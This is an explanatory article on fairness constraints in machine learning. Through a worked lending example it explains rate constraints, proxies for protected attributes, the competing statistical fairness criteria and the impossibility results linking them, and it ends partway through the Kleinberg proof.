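# Non-discrimination as a constraint on a whole dataset's predictions

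## What it means to constrain a whole dataset's predictions

A learned decision system is a computer program whose rule for deciding about people is learned from records of past cases. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse loans, and employers use them to sort job applications. In machine learning, non-discrimination usually means a statistical requirement on how these decisions are distributed across groups, for instance that a lender approve men and women at the same rate. Much of the technical difficulty in meeting this requirement arises because it applies to a collection of decisions, and no single decision can satisfy or break it.

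Each record in the system's training data contains a person's features X, such as income, debts and length of credit history; a protected attribute A, such as race or sex, on which decisions must not discriminate; and the true outcome Y, which is 1 if the person repaid the loan and 0 if not. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) describes lending in these terms. A model uses the features, and sometimes the protected attribute, to compute a decision Ŷ, which is 1 to approve the loan and 0 to refuse it.

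Training means choosing the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to make some measure of error small. The usual measure is an average. A loss function ℓ gives each record a penalty for the mismatch between the model's output f(x) and the true outcome y, and training minimises

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

over the n records. Each term involves one person. A mistake about one applicant adds the same penalty whatever the model does with everybody else, so an algorithm can work through the records a few at a time and adjust the parameters as it goes. Nothing in the sum refers to groups.

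### A lending example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and the protected attribute divides them into two groups, A and B. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 300 would repay. The model approves 240 of those who would repay and 60 of those who would not. Group B has 400 applicants, of whom 120 would repay. The model approves 84 of those who would repay and 28 of those who would not. We assume here that we know whether each applicant would repay. A real lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but almost never learns whether the people it refused would have.

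Five rates describe what happens in each group:

- The **base rate** is the share of the group whose true outcome is positive, here the share who would repay.
- The **selection rate** is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision.
- The **true positive rate** is the share who receive the favourable decision among people whose true outcome is positive.
- The **false positive rate** is the same share among people whose true outcome is negative.
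- **Precision** is the share whose true outcome is positive among people who receive the favourable decision.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Would repay | 300 | 120 | |
| Approved, would repay | 240 | 84 | |
| Approved, would not repay | 60 | 28 | |
| Base rate | 300/600 = 50% | 120/400 = 30% | 20 points |
| Selection rate | 300/600 = 50% | 112/400 = 28% | 22 points |
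| True positive rate | 240/300 = 80% | 84/120 = 70% | 10 points |
| False positive rate | 60/300 = 20% | 28/280 = 10% | 10 points |
| Precision | 240/300 = 80% | 84/112 = 75% | 5 points |
| Accuracy | 480/600 = 80% | 336/400 = 84% | −4 points |

The model's accuracy across both groups is 81.6% (816 of 1,000 cases). It is more accurate in group B, even though a creditworthy applicant there is less likely to get a loan. Most people in group B would not repay, so a model that often refuses loans is usually right about them, and the 36 creditworthy people it turns away lower its accuracy only slightly. Comparing accuracy between groups is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the rates.

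### Why a limit on a gap is global

Suppose the lender must equalize the two groups' selection rates. If it leaves group A alone, it must approve 88 more people in group B, raising the total from 112 to 200. It can choose any 88 of group B's 288 refused applicants, and there are more than 10⁷⁵ ways to do so. Of those 288 people, 36 would repay. If the 88 include all 36, overall accuracy is 80.0%; if they include none, it is 72.8%. The selection rates are equal either way. The lender could also equalize them by leaving group B's approvals unchanged and approving 132 fewer people in group A.

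So a refused applicant in group B cannot show that her own refusal broke the requirement, since the lender could have met it by approving 87 or 88 other people. The effect of one more approval also depends on how many people in group B the lender has already approved. Approving one more person today would narrow the gap by a quarter of a percentage point, but approving that same person would widen it if the lender had already approved more than 200 people in the group.

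The gap in selection rates is a sum in which each approval in group A adds 1/600 and each approval in group B subtracts 1/400. The limit on the gap makes the decisions depend on one another, because it applies to the total, and no single term shows whether the total is within the limit. Precision is harder to handle because its denominator, the number of approvals, changes with the decisions. One more approval in group B moves precision there from 75% to 75.2% if the person would repay and to 74.3% if not, and both changes would be a different size if the lender had approved a different number of people.

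Exact equality is often impossible. Woodworth and colleagues describe a case where one group has two members whose true outcome is positive and the other has three. The true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates match only when the model approves all of these people or none. Practitioners therefore set a tolerance, the largest gap between groups that the constraint allows. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points on selection rates, the lender in the example would need 68 more approvals in group B rather than 88.

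A rate constraint limits a share of decisions, or a difference between such shares, computed over a dataset. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, minimize the usual average loss and treat the limit as a separate condition. Their simplest case requires a classifier to give the positive answer on at least 80% of examples. The lender would minimize the average loss while keeping the gap between the two selection rates within the tolerance.

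Many other requirements on a model don't depend on the whole dataset. A bank might insist that, all else equal, a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, and a single pair of applicants can reveal a violation. Cotter and colleagues contrast such "shape constraints" with their own rate constraints. Fitting a curve that may only rise, for example, involves roughly one constraint per data point, but each depends on only two of the model's parameters, and a training algorithm can check a few at random at every step. A rate constraint generally depends on every parameter and requires a pass over the data to evaluate. There are usually fewer rate constraints, and Cotter and colleagues put the number between 2 and 1,000 in practical problems.

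The same division appears in research on privacy. Training a model with a privacy guarantee requires limiting how much any one record can influence it. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) develops special methods for group requirements. It leaves out individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment, because bounding each person's contribution separately is easier in that case.

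### Why deleting the protected attribute does not enforce the constraint

Removing an attribute such as sex from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness or blindness, does not guarantee equal selection rates across groups. It would if the remaining features carried no information about the group, since a decision computed from them could carry none either, but real features do carry such information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Barocas and Selbst, who use the term "redundant encodings" for group membership that is also recorded in other data.

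*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, uses invented figures to show how a rule based on address can have the same effect as one based on race, a practice known as redlining. In a lender's records, 25% of New Yorkers have a bad credit rating, but in one neighbourhood 95% do. The lender has no record of race, but census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are Black. Of every 100 residents, 5 do not have a bad rating. Even if all 5 are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents have a bad rating, which is about 94%, or some 3.7 times the rate for the city.

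In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from the rest of the data. They scored them by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in a widely used set of US census records, 0.79 for age in German credit data and 0.69 for race in Compas, a dataset on reoffending. It was 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays, where the information can't be removed by deleting a column.

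Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested whether the gap in decisions remains after the protected attribute is deleted. They measured discrimination as the difference in selection rates and trained a decision tree on four datasets, first with the attribute and then without it.

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
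|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 points | 9.32 points |
| US census income | 16.48 points | 16.65 points |
| US communities and crime | 40.14 points | 38.07 points |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91 points | 17.92 points |

Deleting the sex column removed about half the gap in the Dutch data, but in the US census records the gap grew slightly. Deletion didn't help there because one of the remaining columns records whether a person is a "husband" or a "wife".

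Ceccon and colleagues trained a model without access to sex on the same US census records, in which the positive outcome is an income above $50,000. With the original labels, its true positive rate was 8 percentage points higher for men than for women. When they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners, the gap on untouched test data rose to 21 points. When they relabelled all of them, it rose to 55. The model could reproduce this bias against women only because it could infer sex fairly accurately from the other columns. In employment data whose features reveal ethnicity far less well (an AUC of 0.68), the same complete relabelling widened the gap only from 5 points to 9.

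Leakage can occur without a gap in a model's decisions. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) could predict gender from the other columns of a Taiwanese credit dataset with an AUC of up to 0.65, and they conclude that the credit models contain hidden bias. Yet the gaps between men and women in those models' decisions were close to zero, so the models pass a rate constraint. One may think that constraint too weak, but the AUC does not settle which requirement to impose.

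Blinding a model to race and gender can also shift decisions in ways nobody intended. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender whose model used neither attribute. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, less than those to any other group. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers rebuilt a blind model from the same features. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers. In their simulation, a model that used race and gender would raise the approval rate by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower it by 3 points for Black applicants. The audit concerns prices, and its only evidence on approvals is this simulation. Still, the results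 suggest that withholding the attribute does not reliably protect whichever group is worse off.

A lender could also delete proxies, the features that stand in for group membership. Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that firms typically drop the features they have identified as proxies, and that their models predict less well afterwards. Proxies can be hard to find. Correlation averages over everybody, so it can miss a feature that takes a particular value only for some members of one group, and a flexible model can pick out that value. Sharma instead searches each feature for the range of values that most reveals group membership. But this test examines features one at a time, so it can miss several harmless-looking features that reveal a group jointly.

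Removing every trace of the group from what the model sees equalizes selection rates, but not necessarily the other rates. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness* (2026) finds that removing demographic information from a model's internal representations is incompatible with most popular fairness criteria whenever the true outcome is statistically related to the group, as it is in the lending example, where the base rates are 50% and 30%. A lender who wants to close a particular gap therefore has to specify that gap and measure it.

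### From discrimination-aware data mining to rate constraints

Computer scientists first worked on detecting discrimination. In *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini defined discriminatory classification rules and showed formally how a rule that looks safe can become discriminatory when combined with background knowledge. They also reported that removing the discriminatory attributes was "not enough". Kamiran and Calders moved from detecting discrimination to training classifiers that avoid it. They wanted a classifier that, on future cases, had high accuracy and a small difference in selection rates between groups, and they treated these aims as a trade-off.

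The general form came from a group that had more than discrimination in mind. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, noticed that many things engineers want from a classifier are statements about how often it answers yes on some chosen set of examples. A firm can afford to send a catalogue to only 10% of its customers. A new model should seldom contradict the one it replaces. A lender should approve people from two groups at similar rates. If s(D) stands for the share of positive decisions on a dataset D, the last of these becomes

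s(group B) ≥ κ × s(group A)

where κ is a number that the user picks. With κ at 0.9, group B in the lending example would need a selection rate of at least 45%, which happens to be where a tolerance of 5 points also puts it. To constrain the true positive rate, one applies the same formula to smaller datasets, namely the members of each group who would repay. A constraint on selection rates does not need the true outcomes at all, so an engineer can impose it on a large collection of records that nobody has labelled.

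Goh and colleagues called these "dataset constraints", and their algorithm handled only linear classifiers, which score a person by a weighted sum of features. Two years later Cotter and colleagues, several of them from the same team, renamed them rate constraints and extended the method to nonlinear models such as neural networks. They also argued for constraining the gap rather than adding a penalty for it to the loss, because the right weight for a penalty depends on every other penalty in the loss, while a limit of 5 points on the gap keeps its meaning when other limits are added.

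Researchers sort the methods for imposing such a limit into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Pre-processing changes the data. Kamiran and Calders, for example, relabel borderline cases or give records different weights until the base rates agree, and then train as usual. By their formula, the lender in our example would relabel 48 people in each group, which would bring both base rates to 42%. In-processing builds the constraint into training, as Goh and colleagues and Cotter and colleagues do. Post-processing changes the decisions of a finished model. The lender keeps its scores but lowers the score that group B needs for approval until 88 more applicants pass.

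## Choosing a statistical criterion

A lender using any of these methods must first decide which rates should match. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the European Union's AI Act and other laws require developers to remove bias, but that there is no agreed definition of it. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, name demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity as the most widely used. A fifth criterion, calibration within groups, applies to a model's scores rather than its decisions.

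Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, trace these criteria to three statements about statistical independence. Two quantities are independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. As before, Ŷ is the decision, Y the true outcome and A the protected attribute.

- **Ŷ is independent of A.** An applicant's group gives no clue to whether the lender approved her.
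- **Ŷ is independent of A given Y.** Among people who would repay, group gives no clue to the decision, and the same holds among people who would not.
- **Y is independent of A given Ŷ.** Among approved applicants, group gives no clue to who will repay, and the same holds among refused applicants.

The textbook calls the three criteria independence, separation and sufficiency. Demographic parity is another name for independence, and equalized odds is another name for separation. Equal opportunity is a weaker version of separation, and predictive parity is a weaker version of sufficiency. Calibration within groups is slightly stronger than sufficiency applied to scores.

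| Criterion | Statement it comes from | What must match | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ŷ independent of A | Selection rate | 50% | 28% |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ independent of A given Y | True and false positive rates | 80% and 20% | 70% and 10% |
| Equal opportunity | The same, for Y = 1 only | True positive rate | 80% | 70% |
| Predictive parity | Y independent of A given Ŷ, for Ŷ = 1 only | Precision | 80% | 75% |
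| Calibration within groups | Y independent of A given the score | Share who repay at each score | Needs scores | Needs scores |

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the lender in the example narrowly passes predictive parity and fails the three criteria above it. Researchers in educational testing had stated similar criteria by the early 1970s. One of them, Thorndike, wanted each group's selection rate to equal its base rate. The lender comes close to meeting this standard, selecting 50% of group A, where the base rate is 50%, and 28% of group B, where the base rate is 30%.

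### Demographic parity

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

The lender must approve the same share of each group, and it misses by 22 points. (The four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines is a looser version that compares the rates as a ratio.)

The criterion is practical because checking it doesn't require knowing the true outcomes. A lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it always knows whom it approved. For the same reason, mistakes in the recorded outcomes can't distort the check. Barocas and colleagues also report, without endorsing it, the moral argument that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance, so each should receive a share of acceptances in proportion to its size.

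Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, press two objections to demographic parity that Dwork and colleagues had raised in 2012. First, it rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A lender that could foresee every outcome would approve exactly the people who will repay, 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and would miss parity by 20 percentage points. Second, demographic parity allows careless selection. The lender could keep its 300 approvals in group A and pick 200 people from group B at random. The selection rates would then be equal, but only about 60 of the 200 would repay.

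Careless selection in group B can do lasting damage by giving the group a bad track record. Barocas and colleagues compare this to the "glass cliff", in which struggling firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executive, and tend to replace them with White men if the firm goes on to do badly. Even without malice, a lender may choose badly in group B because it has few past customers there to learn from.

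Neither objection is decisive. A perfect predictor reproduces the outcomes on record, and someone who thinks that group B's lower base rate results from unfair treatment will not mind ruling out such a predictor. As for careless selection, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that the best rule under demographic parity sets a separate score cut-off for each group. A lender that minimises its errors subject to the constraint will therefore approve the highest-scoring people in group B and has no reason to choose at random. This answer fails when the scores for group B carry little information, and equal selection rates would not reveal this.

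### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as a repair for both flaws. It has two parts:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, group B)

The first line requires equal true positive rates across groups, and the second requires equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity keeps only the first requirement, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The lender violates both requirements. People in group B who would repay are 10 percentage points less likely to get a loan than people in group A who would repay, and the gap is the same among people who would default.

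A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, since its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate 0% in every group. Drawing lots in group B violates it, because the lender then approves half of the people who would repay and half of those who would not, compared with 80% and 20% in group A. Selection rates can still differ under equalized odds. Woodworth and colleagues give the example that if women truly repay more often than men, a lender may refuse men more often. If our lender applied group A's two rates to group B, it would approve 96 of the 120 people who would repay and 56 of the 280 who would not. The total is 152 people, or 38% of the group, which is 12 percentage points below group A's approval rate.

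The best argument for equalized odds is that it shifts the burden of poor prediction from applicants to the lender. When a model predicts poorly for some group, the creditworthy people in that group usually suffer, because the lender can't pick them out. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores were less predictive for minorities than for white people. With one cut-off for everybody, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not. Under equalized odds, a lender can do no better in any group than in the one it predicts worst. Poor prediction for one group therefore hurts the lender, which, unlike the applicants, can collect better data.

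The standard objection to equalized odds is that it relies on recorded outcomes. Suppose the lender wrongly records that 15 of the 36 creditworthy people it refused in group B would have defaulted. The true positive rate in group B then appears to be 84/105, or 80%, and the lender passes equal opportunity without changing any decisions. The gap in selection rates stays at 22 percentage points.

Barocas and colleagues answer that this is a problem for supervised learning as a whole, since the model learned from the same records. They write that if nobody can agree on an adequate outcome to predict, it may be right to suspend the use of such models. That is a good answer to anyone who would keep the model and drop the criterion, but it doesn't justify the criterion. Records can be good enough to rank applicants within each group and still too biased to compare the groups, and equalized odds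 depends on that comparison.

A weakness of equal opportunity is that it doesn't limit false positives. To reach 80% in group B, the lender must approve 12 more people who would repay, but it can also approve any number who would default. Hardt and colleagues concede that equal opportunity can make loans easier to get for minority applicants who will default. They still think the incentives are right, because the lender loses the money and can respond by predicting better. But defaulting also harms the borrower, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, through fees, penalties and worse access to credit later. Leaving out false positive rates is easier to defend when a mistaken approval doesn't harm the recipient.

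### Predictive parity and calibration within groups

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group B)

Predictive parity requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. Among our lender's approved applicants, 80% repay in group A and 75% in group B. The full third statement also covers refused applicants, of whom 20% (60 of 300) would have repaid in group A and 12.5% (36 of 288) in group B.

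Comparing only the approved applicants creates a loophole. Suppose the lender approved only five people in group B, four of whom repay. Its precision there would be 80%, equal to group A's, even though it refused 116 others who would have repaid. The lender would fail a criterion that also compared refused applicants, because 29% of the 395 people it refused in group B would have repaid, against 20% in group A.

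Calibration within groups makes a similar requirement of scores. For every score s and for both groups,

P(Y = 1 | score = s, group) = s

In each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should repay. Calibration is only slightly stronger than the third independence statement. If the share who repay at each score is already the same in both groups, replacing each score with that share produces calibrated scores.

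We have figures for our lender's decisions but not its model's scores, so we can't tell whether the model is calibrated, though it could be. Suppose the model gives 0.80 to everyone the lender approves in group A and 0.20 to everyone it refuses there, and gives 0.75 and 0.125 to the approved and refused applicants in group B. Each score then equals the share of people with that score who would repay. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 to everyone produces exactly the lender's decisions, including the gaps in selection rates and error rates.

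People who act on a score need it to mean the same thing for everyone. Compas, the source of the reoffending data mentioned earlier, is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with a 7. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who treats every 7 alike will detain some women who pose less risk than men who go free.

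One complaint about calibration is that requiring it changes little, because ordinary training often produces it anyway. Training aims to estimate the probability of a positive outcome, such as repaying a loan, given a person's features. If a model got those probabilities exactly right, people with a score of 0.3 would each have a 30% chance of repaying, so about 30% of them would repay in any group defined by those features. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model, a random forest, to predict income from census records for California, Texas and Florida. Without any fairness constraint, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women. This works only if the model can detect group membership from the data. Compas scores don't take gender into account, which is why they overstate women's risk of reoffending.

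The more serious objection is that a lender can discriminate with calibrated scores by choosing which information to ignore. Suppose our lender scored the people in group B by neighbourhood alone, and that 30% of people repay in each neighbourhood where they live. All 400 would get a score of 0.30, which is perfectly calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude them all, including the 120 who would repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar example to show how close this is to redlining. They add that an inexperienced developer could do the same by accidentally leaving out important features.

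So calibration is better understood as a minimum. It leaves open whether the scores use all the information available, which outcomes and scores alone cannot show. Calibration also has a technical drawback, which is that the training method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) handles demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, but not predictive parity or calibration. Those two condition on the model's own output, which causes the difficulty already described for precision.

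### Conditioning on legitimate factors

A lender may reply that its selection rates differ only because the groups differ in something that ought to count, such as income. Conditional demographic parity takes this into account. It requires equal selection rates among people who share the same value of some factor W:

P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, group B)

Suppose group A has 450 high-income and 150 low-income applicants, while group B has 80 high-income and 320 low-income applicants. If the lender approves 60% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants in both groups, it approves 270 + 30 = 300 people in group A and 48 + 64 = 112 in group B, the same totals as in the example. The lender fails demographic parity by 22 percentage points but satisfies the conditional version exactly.

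Whether to compare applicants with the same income depends on whether income is a legitimate reason for the lender's decisions. Barocas and colleagues warn against conditioning on the mechanism by which someone discriminates. An employer who wants to keep a group out can demand more education than the job needs, and a comparison among equally educated applicants will then show nothing wrong. The lender would have to show that income predicts repayment, and that its decisions don't weight income more heavily than the prediction warrants. Equalized odds makes the same kind of comparison, but among people with the same true outcome. This avoids arguments over which features are legitimate, but it relies on the outcome labels.

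### The risk-distribution objection to error rates

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica, counting scores of five and above as high risk, reported that Compas was biased against Black defendants. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), an essay that opposes equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, reproduces the result. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had high-risk scores. The developers of Compas replied that its predictive values were equal across the two races. Both sides' figures were correct, because an imperfect tool generally can't have both equal false positive rates and equal predictive values when the groups' base rates differ.

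Corbett-Davies and Goel reject both standards. They start from what a sensible decision-maker would do with accurate probabilities. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender g and a default costs it c. Lending to someone who will repay with probability p brings an expected profit of

p × g − (1 − p) × c

which is positive when p is above c / (c + g). If g and c are equal, the cut-off is 50%. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, it is about 86%. The lender approves everyone above the cut-off and refuses everyone below it, whatever their group, so people with equal prospects receive equal treatment.

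The error rates will usually still differ between groups, because they depend on how each group's probabilities are spread around the cut-off, and groups with different base rates cannot have the same spread. With the calibrated scores above and a single cut-off of 0.5, the lender had 10-point gaps between groups in both its true and false positive rates.

A lender that discriminates could also produce these figures. Suppose the 300 people it approves in group A are 200 with a 95% chance of repaying and 100 with a 50% chance. Suppose the 288 it refuses in group B are 48 with a 50% chance and 240 with a 5% chance. The rates are the same as before, but the lender now approves people with a 50% chance of repaying if they are in group A and refuses them if they are in group B. Detecting this requires comparing people near the cut-off, whereas error rates average over everybody, including people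 far from it. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Error rates can also change when nobody's treatment has changed. If the lender advertised to another 280 people in group B who would not repay, and refused them all, its false positive rate for that group would fall from 10% to 5%. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from policing. If police arrest more low-risk members of a group for minor drug offences and courts release them before trial, the group's false positive rate falls.

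Forcing the rates to match can also do harm. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that the right policy is to detain anyone with a risk above 25%. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates then sets the cut-off at 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Courts would jail some white defendants they should release and release some Black defendants they should detain, and much of the resulting crime would fall on Black communities. In a rewritten version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to college admissions, showing that popular formal criteria can produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than a college could get by pursuing those two aims directly.

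Defenders of error rates can accept the mathematics and still think the rates matter. Barocas and colleagues focus on who is harmed by mistakes. A creditworthy person has a 30% chance of refusal in group B and a 20% chance in group A, even if the lender applied a single standard in good faith. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how such differences lead to unequal treatment when people labelled high-risk receive stricter penalties.

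Another answer is that the single cut-off is only as fair as the probabilities behind it. The lender that scored all of group B at 0.30 also applied one cut-off to calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel would call that discrimination, because the lender ignored what it could have known. But an outside auditor may be unable to find out what the lender ignored, and then the best warning available is the gap in error rates, with a true positive rate of 0% in group B against 80% in group A.

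Requiring equal error rates may give developers less incentive to predict better for neglected groups than Hardt and colleagues hope. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel's model predicted violent reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75), so poor information about Black defendants did not cause the gap in false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel were able to close the gap by making the model worse. They gave a mix of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score, and the false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy this way than equal false positive rates alone, because a score that weak will usually also miss many of the people who do reoffend.

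The objection matters less when the model is more accurate. A perfect predictor has the same error rates for every group, whatever their base rates. In experiments on synthetic data, *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) finds that infra-marginality stays close to the classifier's error rate, so an accurate classifier has little of it. The experiments also give some support to Corbett-Davies and Goel, because tightening a group constraint raised both infra-marginality and the error rate.

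Hardt and colleagues treat a violation of their criterion as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. They construct two situations with the same statistics. In one, the best score draws on something like the language spoken at home, which matters only because it reveals the group. In the other, the best score uses wealth, which directly determines whether people repay. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but no test that uses only scores, outcomes and group membership can distinguish them. In *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) analyse the criteria with diagrams of how the variables depend on one another, and they go further, calling equalized odds misleading. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that a gap in error rates measures how unevenly the mistakes fall but does not establish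 discrimination.

### Questions that decide the choice

The choice depends first on whether the outcome labels are reliable, because every criterion here except demographic parity and its conditional version uses them. If the lender suspects that its records understate how many people in group B would repay, it can compare selection rates, perhaps among people with similar incomes, and should give the other criteria little weight. If the labels are reliable, a criterion that rules out perfect prediction is hard to defend, unless the aim is to change how credit is distributed.

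The choice also depends on which mistakes cause harm, and to whom. If the main harm is refusing people who should have been accepted, equal opportunity addresses it directly. If wrongly accepting someone also harms that person, as with a loan they can't afford, there is a case for equalized odds. Calibration matters most when someone else will act on the score, such as a loan officer setting an interest rate, and it needs a separate check on which features the model leaves out.

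The choice of criterion also depends on whether the resource is scarce. Corbett-Davies and colleagues contrast diabetes screening with college admissions. A health service can test everyone who would benefit, so the most accurate estimate of each patient's risk serves all groups, and forcing the rates to match across groups may help nobody. A college has a fixed number of places, and people disagree about how to share them out.

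Finally, the lender's decision to approve a loan gives someone a benefit, while a court's decision to detain someone imposes a burden. Developers of risk tools usually call the bad outcome "positive", which reverses the meaning of the error rates. A creditworthy applicant whom a lender refuses is a false negative, but a harmless defendant whom a court jails is a false positive. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the risk-tool convention, so they describe equal opportunity as equality of false positive rates. Demographic parity and equalized odds give the same result under either convention, but predictive parity does not. If our lender counted refusal and default as the positive results, its precision would be 80% in group A and 87.5% in group B, so it would fail predictive parity with a tolerance of 5 points. If a court copied the lender's rule of equal true positive rates without adjusting for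 the convention, it would equalize detention rates among people who go on to reoffend, but the rule would not limit how unequally it jailed people who do not.

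## Checking which criteria can hold together

When base rates differ between groups, some of these criteria are mathematically impossible to satisfy together, whatever model a lender uses. A lender that sees merit in several of them may therefore be unable to satisfy them all.

### The identity linking the rates

Chouldechova's paper *Fair prediction with disparate impact* relates the rates using the four cells of an outcome table: approved and would repay, approved and would default, refused and would repay, and refused and would default. The table covers a group of n people with base rate p.

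- Of the p × n people who would repay, the lender approves a share equal to the true positive rate. These are its good approvals.
- Precision is the share of approvals that are good, so each good approval comes with (1 − precision)/precision bad ones.
- The false positive rate is the number of bad approvals divided by the (1 − p) × n people who would default.

Putting these together, n cancels:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

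The population fixes p, so any two of the three rates determine the third. Suppose our lender reached a precision of 0.80 and a true positive rate of 0.80 in both groups. The false positive rate must then be 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 in group A and 0.3/0.7 × 0.25 × 0.80, or about 0.086, in group B. Counting people in group B gives the same answer. The lender approves 96 of the 120 people who would repay. For those 96 to make up 80% of approvals, it must also approve 24 of the 280 who would default.

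The table leaves group A as it is and shows what happens in group B when the lender matches different pairs of rates.

| | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 | 60 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, matching true positive rate and precision | 96 | 24 | 30% | 80% | 8.6% | 80% |
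| Group B, matching true and false positive rates | 96 | 56 | 38% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Group B, matching selection rate and true positive rate | 96 | 104 | 50% | 80% | 37% | 48% |

Equal opportunity can therefore hold together with either predictive parity or demographic parity. Demographic parity and predictive parity can also hold together, but not at group A's current approval rate. Approving half of group B at 80% precision would require 160 people who would repay, and group B has only 120. At that precision, the lender could approve at most 37.5% of each group.

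Equalized odds is harder to combine with demographic parity. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (true positive rate − false positive rate). When base rates differ, this product is zero only if the lender approves people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate, as it would by choosing at random.

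*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual summary of Chouldechova's result, that precision and both error rates can match across groups only if base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. Strictly, the identity also allows them to match when an imperfect classifier has no false positives. A lender that approved 240 people in group A and 96 in group B, all of whom would repay, would have 100% precision, an 80% true positive rate and no false positives in either group, yet it would refuse 84 people who would have repaid. Few lenders can avoid every default, so this exception hardly matters in practice.

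### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among people whose true outcome is positive, and the same equality among people whose true outcome is negative. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

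The proof is short. If 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay, the scores of those people add up to the number of them who repay. The same goes for every other score, so under calibration a group's scores add up to the number of its members who would repay. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

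p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

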